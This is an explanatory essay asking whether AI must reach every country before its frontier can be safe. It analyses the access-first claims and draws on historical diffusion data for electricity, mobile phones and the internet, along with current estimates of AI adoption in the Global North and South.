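# Must advanced technology reach every country before its frontier can be safe?

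## What does it mean to say that a technology must spread before it can be safe?

New technologies start in a few places and spread to other people, firms and countries later, sometimes many decades later. Economists call this process diffusion and measure it in two ways. The adoption lag is the number of years between a technology's invention and its arrival in a given country. The intensity of use is how much the country uses the technology once it has arrived, relative to the size of its economy. A country can have a short lag but a low intensity, as when its capital gets electric light early and the villages around it have none.

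Artificial intelligence (AI) is now going through this process, and some people think it should reach all countries before companies build its most powerful versions, or before governments negotiate over the risks of those versions. Part of the appeal of this access-first view is fairness, above all towards the Global South, meaning the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America (also called the "Global Majority"). The view also has a safety argument behind it, which in its boldest form is that a technology must spread before it can be safe. Nearly every word of that claim needs defining, starting with "technology".

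### Which technology?

Electricity and the steam engine belong to a small class of what economists call general-purpose technologies, usually defined by three properties that Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out in 1995. The first is pervasiveness, which the economists Jovanovic and Rousseau, in comparing electricity with information technology, restate as spread to most sectors of the economy. The second is improvement, which they restate as getting better over time, so that costs keep falling. The third is that the technology prompts further inventions, as electricity prompted the refrigerator. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, cite research suggesting that AI may soon have all three.

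A technology that keeps improving never finishes spreading, which is a problem for anyone who wants to wait until it does. By the time one version has reached every country, a better one has appeared somewhere. A measles vaccine, by contrast, changes little from year to year, so a health ministry with enough money and nurses can finish delivering it.

The problem is most acute for frontier AI, the most capable AI systems at a given time. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists rival definitions, including that "frontier AI" is simply hype, and concludes that there is no agreed one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) includes any general-purpose system that is at most a year behind the best ones on broad tests of ability. California's Senate Bill 53 instead defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks) trained with more than 10²⁶ computing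 operations, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) uses no fixed threshold, so its boundary moves with technical progress and with the tools and permissions that people give a system.

The access-first view changes with the definition of frontier AI. Under the one-year definition, frontier AI can hardly ever reach everyone, because a model that takes five years to reach every country stopped being frontier AI about four years earlier. Under the Californian definition, a model above the threshold stays above it, so everyone might one day have one. To make the access-first demand workable, its supporters therefore have to name a fixed level of capability that should reach everybody and hold back only what lies beyond it.

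### How far must it spread?

A person or country can obtain a technology, use it, or build and govern it, and a country can do one of these without the others.

Obtaining the technology is the easiest part. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make a trained model work, and anyone with an internet connection can download them. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, called diffusion "a fancy word for adoption or usage" at a panel in Davos that GZERO Media (2026) staged together with his company. The panel spent much of its time on what people need before they can use AI, including affordable power, reliable internet and skills. Brookings' *Is open-access AI the great safety equalizer for African countries?* reports that only 51.5% of people in Sub-Saharan Africa had access to electricity in 2022, and that countries there averaged 87 blackouts a year, compared with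 one in North America. Many homes in the region would therefore get little use from a model, even one that is free to download.

Even fewer countries build the technology. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) divides the world into "producer states", in practice the United States and China, and "dependent states", which are all the others, to varying degrees. Governing is related to building, but a country with no AI laboratory can still vote on the rules. New America's *Unlocking a Just AI Transition* asks that developing countries get both an equal seat in the bodies that govern AI and access to cutting-edge models, along with the capacity to adapt them safely.

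A statement like "AI has reached Kenya" could mean that Kenyans can download a model, that many of them use one at work, or that Kenya has some power over what the model does and whether it stays available.

### Safe from what?

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malfunctions, malicious use and systemic risks, which cover effects on labour markets and human autonomy. Other people worry most that a few companies or governments will use AI to rule everyone else. So "safe" has at least four meanings, and spreading the technology affects each one differently.

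Safety can mean avoiding accidents and loss of control, so that the system does what its operators intend and they can correct it or switch it off. Ordinary accidents depend on where people use a system. Tech Policy Press' *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* describes machine translations that rendered antibiotics as insecticides in languages that developers pay little attention to. More use in those languages would at first expose more patients to such errors, but it would probably also give developers the reports and the motive to fix them. Whether a laboratory can control its newest system depends mostly on what that laboratory knows and does, so giving a farmer in Malawi last year's chatbot barely changes the risk of losing control.

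Safety can also mean that nobody misuses the technology. A protective technology, such as a vaccine or a software patch, mainly reduces harm, so its spread is nearly always good. A dual-use technology serves both peaceful and harmful purposes, so wider access may also mean proliferation, the spread of a dangerous capability to more holders. Much of AI is dual-use. A program that finds flaws in software helps both the people who patch them and the people who use them to break in. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

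In a third sense, "safe" means free from domination, so that no company, government or machine can impose its will on everybody else. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, told Axios in *Zuckerberg* (2026) that centralization worries him more than any of the specific risks others talk about. The claim that spread is necessary looks strongest in this sense, since one party holding a decisive technology is more or less what domination is. But the level of spread matters. Suppose that three billion people rent their AI from one company. Use has spread very widely, yet the company can still raise the price, change the model's behaviour or cut a country off. Only spreading the power to build or govern AI would help with that.

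A final risk is social breakdown, such as mass unemployment or courts and hospitals that cannot cope. *Will AI resilience protect developing nations?* argues that most of the developing world lacks the institutions to adapt to powerful, unsecured AI by 2030, so incautious release could hurt those regions most. In that argument the danger comes from fast spread, but slow spread could also do harm. According to Tech Policy Press' *The Dangers of Imposing Global North Approaches to AI Governance*, countries with advanced AI industries worry mainly about misuse, while developing countries worry more about "missed use", the gains in farming, health and schooling that they would forgo.

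Releasing a very capable model free to the whole world could reduce the risk of domination, increase the risk of misuse, and leave the risk of losing control of the next model about the same. Someone who calls the release "safer" has to say which risk they mean or explain how to weigh the risks against each other.

### Four claims

People who speak of sharing AI for the sake of safety may have any of these in mind:

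- (a) Everyone has a moral claim to benefit from the technology.
- (b) Wide access makes the world safer.
- (c) Frontier development should wait until access is wide.
- (d) Talks on frontier risk should wait until access is wide.

Claim (a) is about what people owe one another. Claim (b) is about cause and effect, and evidence could count for or against it. Claims (c) and (d) are advice on what to do and in what order.

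Claim (b) also comes in several strengths, and a campfire is enough to show them. Oxygen is necessary for the fire: without it there is none. It is not sufficient, because air can surround a pile of cold logs all winter and nothing happens. Oxygen, dry wood and enough heat are sufficient together. Kindling only contributes. It makes a fire more likely, but a patient person with a blowtorch can manage without. Write S for "the world is safe from this technology" and D for "the technology has spread widely". Then:

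- D is necessary if S never occurs without D. One case of safety without wide spread refutes this.
- D is sufficient if S always follows from D. One case of wide spread without safety refutes this.
- D contributes if P(S | D) > P(S | not D), other things equal: safety is more probable with spread than without it. No single case settles this.

"A technology must spread before it can be safe" asserts a strict precondition, meaning that safety is impossible without spread. That makes it much easier to refute than the modest claim that spread helps. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh describe a middle position, in which something is the "best feasible" way to reach a goal because the alternatives exist in theory but are probably out of reach in practice. Strict necessity is probably too strong a reading of most slogans, since "the only way" in a speech may well mean "the only way likely to work".

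The word "before" adds a claim about timing. A fire needs oxygen while it burns, but not a week earlier. Wide access could likewise be necessary for safety and still arrive alongside frontier development. Someone could therefore accept that spread is necessary and still reject claim (c), that development should wait, because (c) needs three more premises: that nobody should build frontier systems while safety is lacking, that waiting would bring access to the countries without it, and that frontier research is not itself what makes older models cheap enough to spread.

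### Why a right to benefit settles so little

The most common mistake is to infer the other claims from claim (a). A town's residents may all have a claim to electricity from the power station, but it doesn't follow that each of them should have a key to the control room. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, who defend (a), accept that dual-use technologies may call for limits on sharing knowledge, and point out that tools and services can deliver the benefit instead. Proposals for benefit-sharing, which would give countries without frontier AI some of its gains through money, technology or access, make the same distinction. In *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, Okolo, Reis and colleagues combine redistribution and technology transfer with the non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities, which would make little sense if a right to benefit implied that all access is safe.

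Nor does (a) imply that development should wait. People can honour a right to benefit while they keep building, and some of the benefits they will owe may come from systems that do not exist yet. The right also gives no reason to postpone negotiations, and may give a reason to start them sooner. People without access to frontier AI are still exposed to its risks. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, treats the important risks as falling on all of humanity, not only on the states that develop AI. People who bear those risks and have had none of the gains have, if anything, a stronger interest in early negotiations.

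Claims (c) and (d) are also hard to reconcile. Rival companies and governments are unlikely to hold back frontier development on their own, so getting them all to wait would probably require an agreement. Negotiating it would involve talks on frontier risk, which (d) would postpone.

### Who holds what

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh openly defend claim (a), and so does Pope Leo XIV. In the Vatican's *Magnifica humanitas* (2026), he counts patents, algorithms and data among the goods meant for everyone and calls for universal access to technology and to the education needed to use it.

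The best-known advocates of (b) are from companies that sell AI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called AI's democratisation "the only fair and safe path forward", in the words of ThePrint's *Democratisation of AI only fair and safe path forward* (2026), which implies that spread is a necessary condition for safety. He did not go as far as (d), because at the same summit he said that the world "urgently" needs regulation, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI's Altman Says World 'Urgently' Needs AI Regulation* (2026). Zuckerberg comes closer to treating spread as a sufficient condition in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, and he opposes slowing American releases even by a month, so he holds (b) and rejects (c).

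Claim (d) is more an emphasis than a doctrine. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) describes the February 2026 summit in New Delhi, where Altman spoke, as turning from hazards towards spreading AI's benefits, but that change of agenda does not amount to a demand that risk talks stop. Some advocates for the same countries reject the supposed trade-off between safety and development. Wiaterek and Perlo, in *AI Safety and Security Enable Innovation in Global Majority Countries*, call it a false dichotomy.

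No prominent author appears to hold (c) in its strictest form, that nobody should develop frontier AI further until existing AI has reached every country. Some hold related views. Altman writes in *Our principles* (2026) that society has to contend with "each successive level" of capability and that this takes time, though he sets no threshold of global access. Leo XIV at times defends a slower pace of adopting AI, which is nearly the reverse of spreading it first. New America states a precondition that involves access, but for a just transition rather than a safe one. Even people who want to limit frontier AI by treaty don't usually make access a condition for lifting the limit. Finke weighs a fixed term of years, withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances, progress in preparedness and a consensus of experts, none of which involves a country's access to AI.

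## How long did earlier general-purpose technologies take to reach every country?

Electricity, the telephone and the internet have reached practically every country, though none has reached every person. Much of what economists know about how quickly technologies spread comes from Diego Comin and his co-authors, who assembled two centuries of records on about a hundred technologies. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) followed 15 of them in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them 45 years after their invention on average, with shorter lags for newer technologies.

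An average like that shows only when a technology arrived, so *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) estimates both how long each technology took to reach each country and how intensively it was used there.

### One curve, moved two ways

The number of telephone lines in a country, divided by the size of its economy, climbs steeply at first and then flattens when plotted over time on a logarithmic scale. An earlier paper, *The Intensive Margin of Technology Adoption*, has such a chart of landline calls in the United States, Australia, Japan, Malawi, Pakistan and Burkina Faso. The six curves have roughly the same shape but are shifted sideways and up or down.

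The sideways slide is the adoption lag. If telephones reached a country thirty years after they reached the United States, its curve sits thirty years further to the right. The vertical slide is the intensity of use. If the same country, long after its first telephones, still has half as many lines per dollar of income as the United States, its curve is lower, and in the model it stays lower permanently. Because the measure divides by income, low intensity means that the country uses less of the technology than expected for its income.

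Old records often miss a technology's first years, so Comin and Mestieri infer its arrival date from the bend in its adoption curve. The curve bends most when the technology is new, so if growth is slowing faster in one of two otherwise similar countries, that country probably started more recently. They took the shape of each technology's curve from countries with long records, mainly the United States, Britain and France, then estimated how far they had to shift every other country's curve to fit. The method fails if countries follow curves of different shapes, but when Comin and Mestieri let the shape vary, they could not reject a common shape in 94% of cases.

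The two slides then go into a formula for the productivity of a whole economy. When growth is steady and a country's lag and intensity are the same for all technologies, it simplifies to

A = C × I × e^(g(t − D))

where

- A is the country's productivity,
- I is its intensity of use,
- D is its adoption lag in years,
- t is the current year,
- g is the yearly growth rate of the world's best technology, counting both new inventions and better versions of old ones,
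- e is the constant 2.718..., the base of natural logarithms,
- C collects everything else.

A country with a lag of 40 years is, in effect, using the technology of 40 years ago, and a low I scales down its output from that technology. Income changes a little more than proportionally with A, because a more productive economy also produces more equipment to work with.

Under the formula, the same delay creates a larger income gap when the frontier moves faster. Comin and Mestieri estimate that in 1820 the average lag was 42.5 years longer outside the West than in it. Before the Industrial Revolution, the best technology raised incomes by about 0.2% a year, so a delay of 42.5 years made income in the leading country e^(0.002 × 42.5) ≈ 1.09 times that in the lagging one. At the modern rate of 2% a year, the same delay makes the ratio e^(0.02 × 42.5) ≈ 2.3.

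### Arrival sped up and use fell behind

Comin and Mestieri applied the model to 25 major technologies, from the mule spindle of 1779 to the internet, which they date to 1983, in 139 countries. They kept the estimates that were plausible and precise, about 65% of them. The average lag was 42 years, but the spread was very wide: a tenth of the lags were 8 years or less and another tenth were 82 or more. Their averages for eight of the technologies, with intensity converted from logarithms, are:

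| Technology | Invented | Adoption lag (years) | Intensity of use (Western level = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spindles | 1779 | 130 | 83 |
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 110 | 75 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 49 | 34 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 47 | 48 |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 | 27 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 55 |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 | 48 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 47 |

The time technologies took to reach countries fell everywhere, and it fell faster outside the West. On Comin and Mestieri's fitted trend lines, a technology from 1820 took about 37 years to reach a Western country and 79 years to reach a non-Western one. A technology from 1983 took about 11 and 14 years, respectively.

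The gap in intensity of use, by contrast, widened. Comin and Mestieri put the non-Western average at 47% of the Western level, but the table behind that figure includes Western countries, so the actual non-Western average is probably lower. Their trend for non-Western countries alone falls from about 55% of the Western level for a technology invented in 1820 to about 24% for one invented in 1983. Individual technologies vary widely around that trend (personal computers did better than cars), so it is a poor guide to any one of them.

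This finding is compatible with an earlier one that seems to contradict it. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that countries converge in their use of a typical technology by about 4% a year, and three times faster for technologies developed since 1925 than for older ones. Over the life of one technology, latecomers partly catch up as they adopt it more widely. Comin and Mestieri compare the gap that remains in the long run, which has been larger for newer technologies.

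In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026) repeated the exercise with 31 technologies, adding solar and wind power, electric vehicles and three generations of mobile network. They found an average lag of 41 years and an intensity of 53%. Newer technologies did not always spread faster. Solar power, which dates from 1954, had an average lag of 56 years. The kind of technology explained about twice as much of the variation in lags as the country did, which is a reason to be cautious about any single historical comparison, including one with AI.

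### What the gap in use did to incomes

Average income in the West (here Western Europe, the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Japan) was 1.9 times the average elsewhere in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. Comin and Mestieri calculate that the ratio grew by a factor of 3.9, though the rounded figures give 3.8.

To see how much of this came from technology, they started two imaginary economies before the Industrial Revolution and gave them the same technological frontier, whose growth speeds up in 1765, the year of James Watt's steam engine. The economies differ only in their lags and intensities, which follow the estimated trends. From 1820 to 2000, the income gap between them widens by a factor of 2.9, about three quarters of the real increase.

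The model comes very close to the actual income ratio in 2000 only because two errors offset each other. It starts with too wide a gap in 1820, a ratio of 2.5 instead of the actual 1.9, and then widens it too slowly, by a factor of 2.95 (the more exact figure). This gives a ratio of 7.4 in 2000, compared with the actual 7.2.

Switching off one factor at a time in the model separates the effects of late arrival and intensity of use. Late arrival accounted for about half of the modelled divergence in incomes during the nineteenth century. After that, lags converged quickly enough that the income ratio in 2000 would have been almost the same as in 1820 if intensity of use had stayed at its pre-industrial level. In the model, incomes kept diverging through the twentieth century because the gap in intensity of use widened.

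New technologies arrived sooner each time, but the countries that received them still fell further behind in relative terms. This weakens a version of the access-first view under which AI only has to arrive in every country.

Comin and Mestieri's method can't show why use diverged, and they say they do not try to explain it. Their intensity figure includes whatever keeps a country's use of a technology low after accounting for income and the date of arrival. The cause could be taxes on equipment, roads that are bad for trucks, banks that won't lend to small firms, or an industry that has persuaded the government to keep a rival out, and each would need a different remedy.

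The data has other gaps. Comin and Mestieri chose the 25 technologies because good records exist for them, and they assume that these represent all the inventions of two centuries. The records are national totals, so they don't show whether ten million telephone lines serve everyone or only the cities. They also don't cover accidents or misuse, so finding out whether spread made any of these technologies safer requires looking at their individual histories.

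### Electricity

Thomas Edison's company opened its power station on Pearl Street in Manhattan in 1882. Electricity spread slowly even in the United States. *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats* summarises figures from the economist Paul David showing that by 1899 only 3% of American homes had electric light and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories. Factories took roughly forty years from the start of the electrical age to get about half their power from electric motors.

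Factory buildings were part of the reason. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine drove every machine through overhead shafts and belts. An owner who replaced the engine with one large electric motor gained little. The big gains came from giving each machine its own motor, which let managers arrange the machines in the order of the work. But that often required a new factory, and the old one still made money. American manufacturing productivity grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* recounts how, in 1990, David used this delay to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity.

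Electricity is taking much longer to reach everybody. *Tracking SDG 7*, the yearly report on energy access by the International Energy Agency (IEA), IRENA, UNSD, the World Bank and WHO, gives the latest count. In 2024, 142 years after Pearl Street, 655 million people had no electricity, 563 million of them in Sub-Saharan Africa. Only 5% of people in South Sudan had it, 13% in Chad and 16% in Malawi. The IEA's own *Access to electricity stagnates, leaving globally 730 million in the dark* (2025) gave a higher figure for the same year.

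Progress towards universal access to electricity has nearly stopped. SEforALL (2026), an organisation that promotes energy access, reports that 89 million people gained electricity in 2024, but the number without it fell by only 11.5 million because population growth absorbed most of the gain. The five agencies' *Access to Electricity* (2026) projects that the share of people with access will rise only from 92% to 92.5% by 2030. At that pace, the last 7.5 points would take the rest of the century.

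Lack of money is the main obstacle, both for households and for those supplying the electricity. The five agencies estimate that only 22% of households without electricity earn enough to pay the monthly cost of a basic service. Many families who live beside the grid cannot afford the connection fee or the wiring, according to the World Bank's *Accelerating universal energy access* (2026). In *Lack of capital presents a major impediment to universal electricity access*, the IEA reports that less than $2.5 billion was committed to new connections in Sub-Saharan Africa in one recent year. Even so, Central and Southern Asia's share of the world's people without electricity fell from 36% in 2010 to 3% in 2024, after governments there extended the grid and incomes rose.

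Electrical safety rules appeared almost as soon as electric lighting did, because early wiring started fires and insurers had to pay for them. A society of electrical engineers in London published rules against fire risks in 1882, the year the Pearl Street power station opened. American insurers, engineers and architects agreed on the first National Electrical Code in 1897, when very few American homes were wired. The rules improved over the following decades as more people used electricity and more things went wrong, so use probably did help safety. But Americans learned to wire houses safely from use in their own country, while most of the world's people still had no electricity.

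This is a fairly clear counterexample to the claim that a technology must reach everyone before it can be safe, at least where "safe" means free from ordinary accidents. It may not apply to harms that spread between countries. Chicago could solve its problem alone because a kitchen fire there doesn't spread to Lagos, as an infection that a vaccine could have stopped might.

### Mobile phones

The first handheld mobile phone dates from 1973. Comin and Mestieri estimate that the average country adopted mobile phones 14 years later, compared with 49 years for the landline. Many poor countries never built much of a landline network and went straight to mobile phones. This is the standard example of leapfrogging, which means adopting a newer technology without first adopting the older one.

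A landline company has to run a wire to each house and depends on the household to keep paying. One mobile tower serves everyone within several kilometres, and prepaid credit lets customers with irregular incomes buy a few minutes at a time, without a contract or bank account. Handsets also became cheap, and many were sold second-hand. ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that 84% of people aged ten and over now own a mobile phone, compared with 57% in low-income countries.

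The benefits of mobile phones are unusually well measured. In *The Digital Provide* (2007), the economist Robert Jensen studied fishermen in the Indian state of Kerala. Phone companies switched on their networks in one stretch of coast after another between 1997 and 2001, so Jensen could compare areas that had phones with areas that did not yet have them. Before phones, a boat normally landed its catch at its home beach. If too many others had done the same, the buyers ran out and the crew threw fish away, while a market a few kilometres along the coast might be short of fish. With phones, crews could call around while still at sea. Prices in different markets moved close together, and waste, which had been 5 to 8% of the catch, almost disappeared. Fishermen's profits rose by about 8% and consumers paid about 4% less.

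Selling fish is close to an ideal use for a phone, because fish rots within hours and the crews already had boats that could reach another market. A phone is less useful to a farmer who has only one buyer and no truck.

M-Pesa, which lets people send money by text message and deposit or withdraw cash through agents at small shops, has had a broader effect. The Kenyan company Safaricom launched it in 2007. In 2016, Tavneet Suri and William Jack reported that access to it had lifted about 194,000 households, or 2% of all households in Kenya, out of poverty. They compared places where many M-Pesa agents had opened with places where few had. Milford Bateman and other critics object that the estimate leaves out costs such as household debt and small businesses that failed. An earlier finding by Jack and Suri seems more reliable to me than the poverty figure alone because it shows how M-Pesa helped.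 When illness or a bad harvest struck, households without M-Pesa cut their consumption by about 7%, while users did not have to because relatives could send them money quickly.

The gap in use may also have stopped widening with phones. Fink and colleagues find that the gap between developing and advanced economies is narrowing for technologies from after 1990. They put developing economies at 110% of the advanced level for second-generation (2G) mobile networks and 135% for 4G. WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026*, from the United Nations agency for patents and other intellectual property, calls the change a "dramatic reversal".

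The evidence is weaker than that phrase implies. All the post-1990 technologies in the study are mobile networks, and the figures count people who live within range of a signal, whether or not they own a phone. For mobile phones themselves, the same study gives an intensity of only 43%. Only 23 of the 110 countries with 2G data yielded a usable estimate. Leapfrogging has certainly happened with landlines, but it is much less clear whether poor countries now use new technologies as intensively as rich ones. Phones also need charging, so they haven't let any country skip electricity.

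Safety limits on radio emissions from mobile phones came before most people had one, but rules about what people do with phones came after those uses had spread. The United States set emission limits in 1996, and an international scientific commission published its own in 1998, when about one person in twenty worldwide had a mobile subscription. Kenya's central bank let the mobile money service M-Pesa start in 2007 without a dedicated law, and parliament passed a law for payment systems in 2011, when millions of Kenyans already relied on the service. Regulators could base the emission limits on laboratory measurements, but they had much less evidence about mobile money until people were using it.

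### The internet

The internet arrived faster than any other technology in Comin and Mestieri's sample, with an average lag of six years. It could use existing telephone lines, and later mobile networks, and its open technical standards let universities and companies join without buying a licence. WIPO concludes more generally that technologies spread quickly when they can use existing infrastructure and slowly when they need a new network.

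ITU estimates that, after forty-three years, 6.3 billion people, or 76% of the world's population, use the internet and 2 billion do not. The share is 93% in high-income countries and 32% in low-income ones. Worldwide, it is 82% in cities and 63% in rural areas.

Lack of network coverage explains little of why people remain offline. About 97% of people live within range of at least a 3G network, so at least seven in eight of those offline could connect if they had a device, the money and a reason to. Price is one barrier. A basic mobile data plan costs 1.2% of average income in the median country but 6.1% in the median least developed country, three times the usual target of 2%. Other barriers are a lack of skills and a lack of electricity at home.

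People who do get online in poor countries also use the internet less. A mobile broadband subscription carries about 20 gigabytes a month in high-income countries and 3.4 in low-income ones. Coverage by 3G networks became nearly universal only after rich countries had started rolling out 5G, which covers 86% of people in high-income countries and 4% in low-income ones.

The internet's first security measures followed an accident in November 1988, when the network linked perhaps 60,000 computers. A graduate student named Robert Morris released a program that copied itself far faster than he had intended and disabled several thousand machines. Within weeks the American defence research agency funded a team at Carnegie Mellon University to coordinate responses to such incidents. An international treaty against cybercrime, the Budapest Convention, opened for signature in 2001, when fewer than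 one person in ten was online. Broad rules for social networks took much longer. The European Union's Digital Services Act applied in full only from 2024, years after the spread of hatred on Facebook in Myanmar had shown the harm these networks could do.

All of these measures came before universal access, and none made the internet completely safe. Each country could manage electricity on its own, but an attacker can break into a hospital's computers from another continent, so cooperation between governments matters more for the internet. Starting early had a drawback for that cooperation. European governments had drafted the Budapest Convention with the United States, Canada, Japan and South Africa, and Russia and India stayed out. Russia pushed for a separate treaty at the United Nations, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024. India objected in particular that it had had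 no part in writing the convention. Including India in the first negotiations might have met that objection, but more internet connections would not have.

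## How evenly has AI spread so far?

Generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code on request, spread over existing networks to phones and computers that people already had. Within about three years of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, nearly every country had users. The most complete estimates of their number come from Microsoft, whose report on the second quarter of 2026 covers 147 economies, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026). In that quarter, 18.8% of the world's working-age people used generative AI. The Thai news site RYT9 (2026) reports that the share was 28.8% in the Global North, meaning the richer industrial countries, and 16.2% in the Global South.

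Individual countries differ much more than those two averages do. Adoption is 64.3% in Singapore, 49.6% in France and 13.4% in Thailand. Most of the leading AI companies are based in the United States, yet adoption there is only 33.0%, which ranks 21st, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

Press reports give different second-quarter figures for AI use in the United Arab Emirates, which ranks first. RYT9 gives 73.3%, as does the Emirati newspaper البيان in *الإمارات تتصدر استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي التوليدي عالمياً بنسبة 73.3 %* (2026), while 凤凰网 gives 70.1%. The correct figure is almost certainly 73.3%, because 70.1% is exactly the first-quarter figure in Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) and was probably carried over by mistake.

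### How Microsoft counts AI users

Microsoft cannot observe everyone who uses AI, so it starts from what it can observe, which is activity on computers that run its own software. Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026) puts the number of Windows devices behind the estimate at more than a billion. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, explain how Microsoft adjusts these anonymous records to represent a whole population. In the simplified form that MBI Deep Dives' *AI diffusion* gives, the calculation is

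U = a × d × m

where

- U is the share of working-age people who use AI,
- a is the share of Microsoft's users who used an AI tool, including tools from other companies,
- d is the share of the population with a desktop device,
- m is a factor for each country that adds people who use AI on their phones.

In a hypothetical country where 40% of Microsoft's users use AI, 25% of people have a computer and the phone factor m is 1.5, the estimate is 0.40 × 0.25 × 1.5 = 15%. If the true value of m were 2, the same data would give 20%. The phone factor matters most where few people own computers, so the estimates are probably least reliable for the poorest countries. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that relying only on Microsoft's records may bias the results.

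China shows how large the error could be. AIport's *AI diffusion or AI visibility* points out that official Chinese statistics for 2025 put use at about 36.5% of the population, whereas Microsoft's estimate for the first half of that year was 15.4%. The two sources count different age groups, and an official survey may define users broadly. But many Chinese people use AI through phone apps, which Windows does not record.

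Because China has nearly a quarter of the Global South's working-age people, using the official number would raise the South's share in early 2025 from 13.1% to about 18%, cutting the gap with the North roughly in half. Microsoft's figures imply a share of about 12% for the rest of the South, whichever number is used for China.

Microsoft's measure also counts someone who asked a chatbot one question in three months the same as a programmer who has AI agents working all day. And it leaves out people who benefit from AI without using a generative tool, such as farmers who planted by the forecasts of the monsoon's arrival that India's agriculture ministry texted to about 38 million farmers in 2025. Those forecasts were made partly with AI weather models.

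### Is the gap growing?

Microsoft describes the divide between North and South as widening. Its four latest estimates support that description, and they also support the opposite one:

| Period | North | South | Gap (percentage points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
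| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The gap in percentage points grew by more than a quarter while the ratio hardly changed, because the two shares grew at nearly the same percentage rate from different starting points. If one town has 200 cars and another has 100, and both numbers double, the first town still has twice as many cars, but its lead grows from 100 to 200.

Microsoft is also counting in percentage points when it writes that adoption grew more than twice as fast in the North as in the South in the first quarter of 2026. The North gained 2.8 points and the South 1.3. Relative to their starting levels, however, the North grew by about 11% and the South by about 9%. In the second quarter, both grew by about 5%.

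We can't predict from either trend where the South will end up. A share cannot exceed 100%, so the North's lead in percentage points must eventually stop growing, as it did for mobile phones once nearly everyone in rich countries had one. If two regions followed the same S-shaped curve a few years apart, the gap between them would widen at first and then shrink.

The delay is short so far. The South reached 16.2% in the second quarter of 2026. The North passed that level sometime between ChatGPT's launch and early 2025, so the South is between one and three and a half years behind. The South also has roughly two thirds of the users Microsoft counts, because about four fifths of the world's working-age people live there.

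In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, some of them at OpenAI, found that about a tenth of the world's adults used ChatGPT by July 2025, and that use had grown especially fast in countries with average incomes between $10,000 and $40,000. These figures suggest more catching up than Microsoft's do, though they cover one product and mostly an earlier period.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, finds a much steeper divide. Its Economic Index report of September 2025 compares each country's share of Claude use with its share of the world's working-age population. The United States had 3.6 times its proportionate share and India 0.27 times, so the average American of working age used Claude about 13 times as much as the average Indian. More than half of Indian use was for programming, compared with about a third worldwide, which suggests that Claude had not yet reached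 much of India beyond its software industry. In its January 2026 report, Anthropic saw no sign that countries with low use were catching up. Claude's users are not typical of AI users, because it is popular with programmers and paying businesses. But Anthropic counts conversations while Microsoft counts people, and the gap in the amount of use may well be larger than the gap in the number of users.

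### What a person needs before using AI

Microsoft sets its estimates for early 2026 beside older figures on electricity, internet use and basic digital skills:

| Share of population with | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 98.1% | 88.9% |
| Internet use | 90.1% | 65.7% |
| Basic digital skills | 70.1% | 48.2% |
| Use of generative AI | 27.5% | 15.4% |

Dividing the last row by the second gives the share of internet users who use AI, about 31% in the North and 23% in the South. Among people already online, the North's lead falls from nearly 80% to about 30%, so missing electricity and connections account for roughly half of the overall gap. This is a generous estimate of what new connections would achieve, because the people who come online last tend to be older and poorer than those already online. The smaller gap among internet users still fits the finding by Misra and colleagues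 that demand for AI is substantial among internet users in lower-income countries.

Microsoft's *Understanding global AI diffusion* (2025) estimates that nearly four billion people lack the basics for using AI. Most of them have electricity but lack an affordable device or data plan, or the skills to use one. These were also the main obstacles to internet use.

Better chatbots also cost money, usually $20 a month. That comes to $240 a year, at least a fifth of average income in any country that the World Bank classes as low-income. Free versions exist, but companies usually limit how much people can use them and keep the strongest models for subscribers. Some firms have cut prices to win new markets. In November 2025, OpenAI began offering Indians a free year of its cheaper ChatGPT Go plan. The Chinese company DeepSeek offers a free chatbot and publishes its models' weights. Microsoft's *Global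 AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) describes DeepSeek's rapid growth in Africa.

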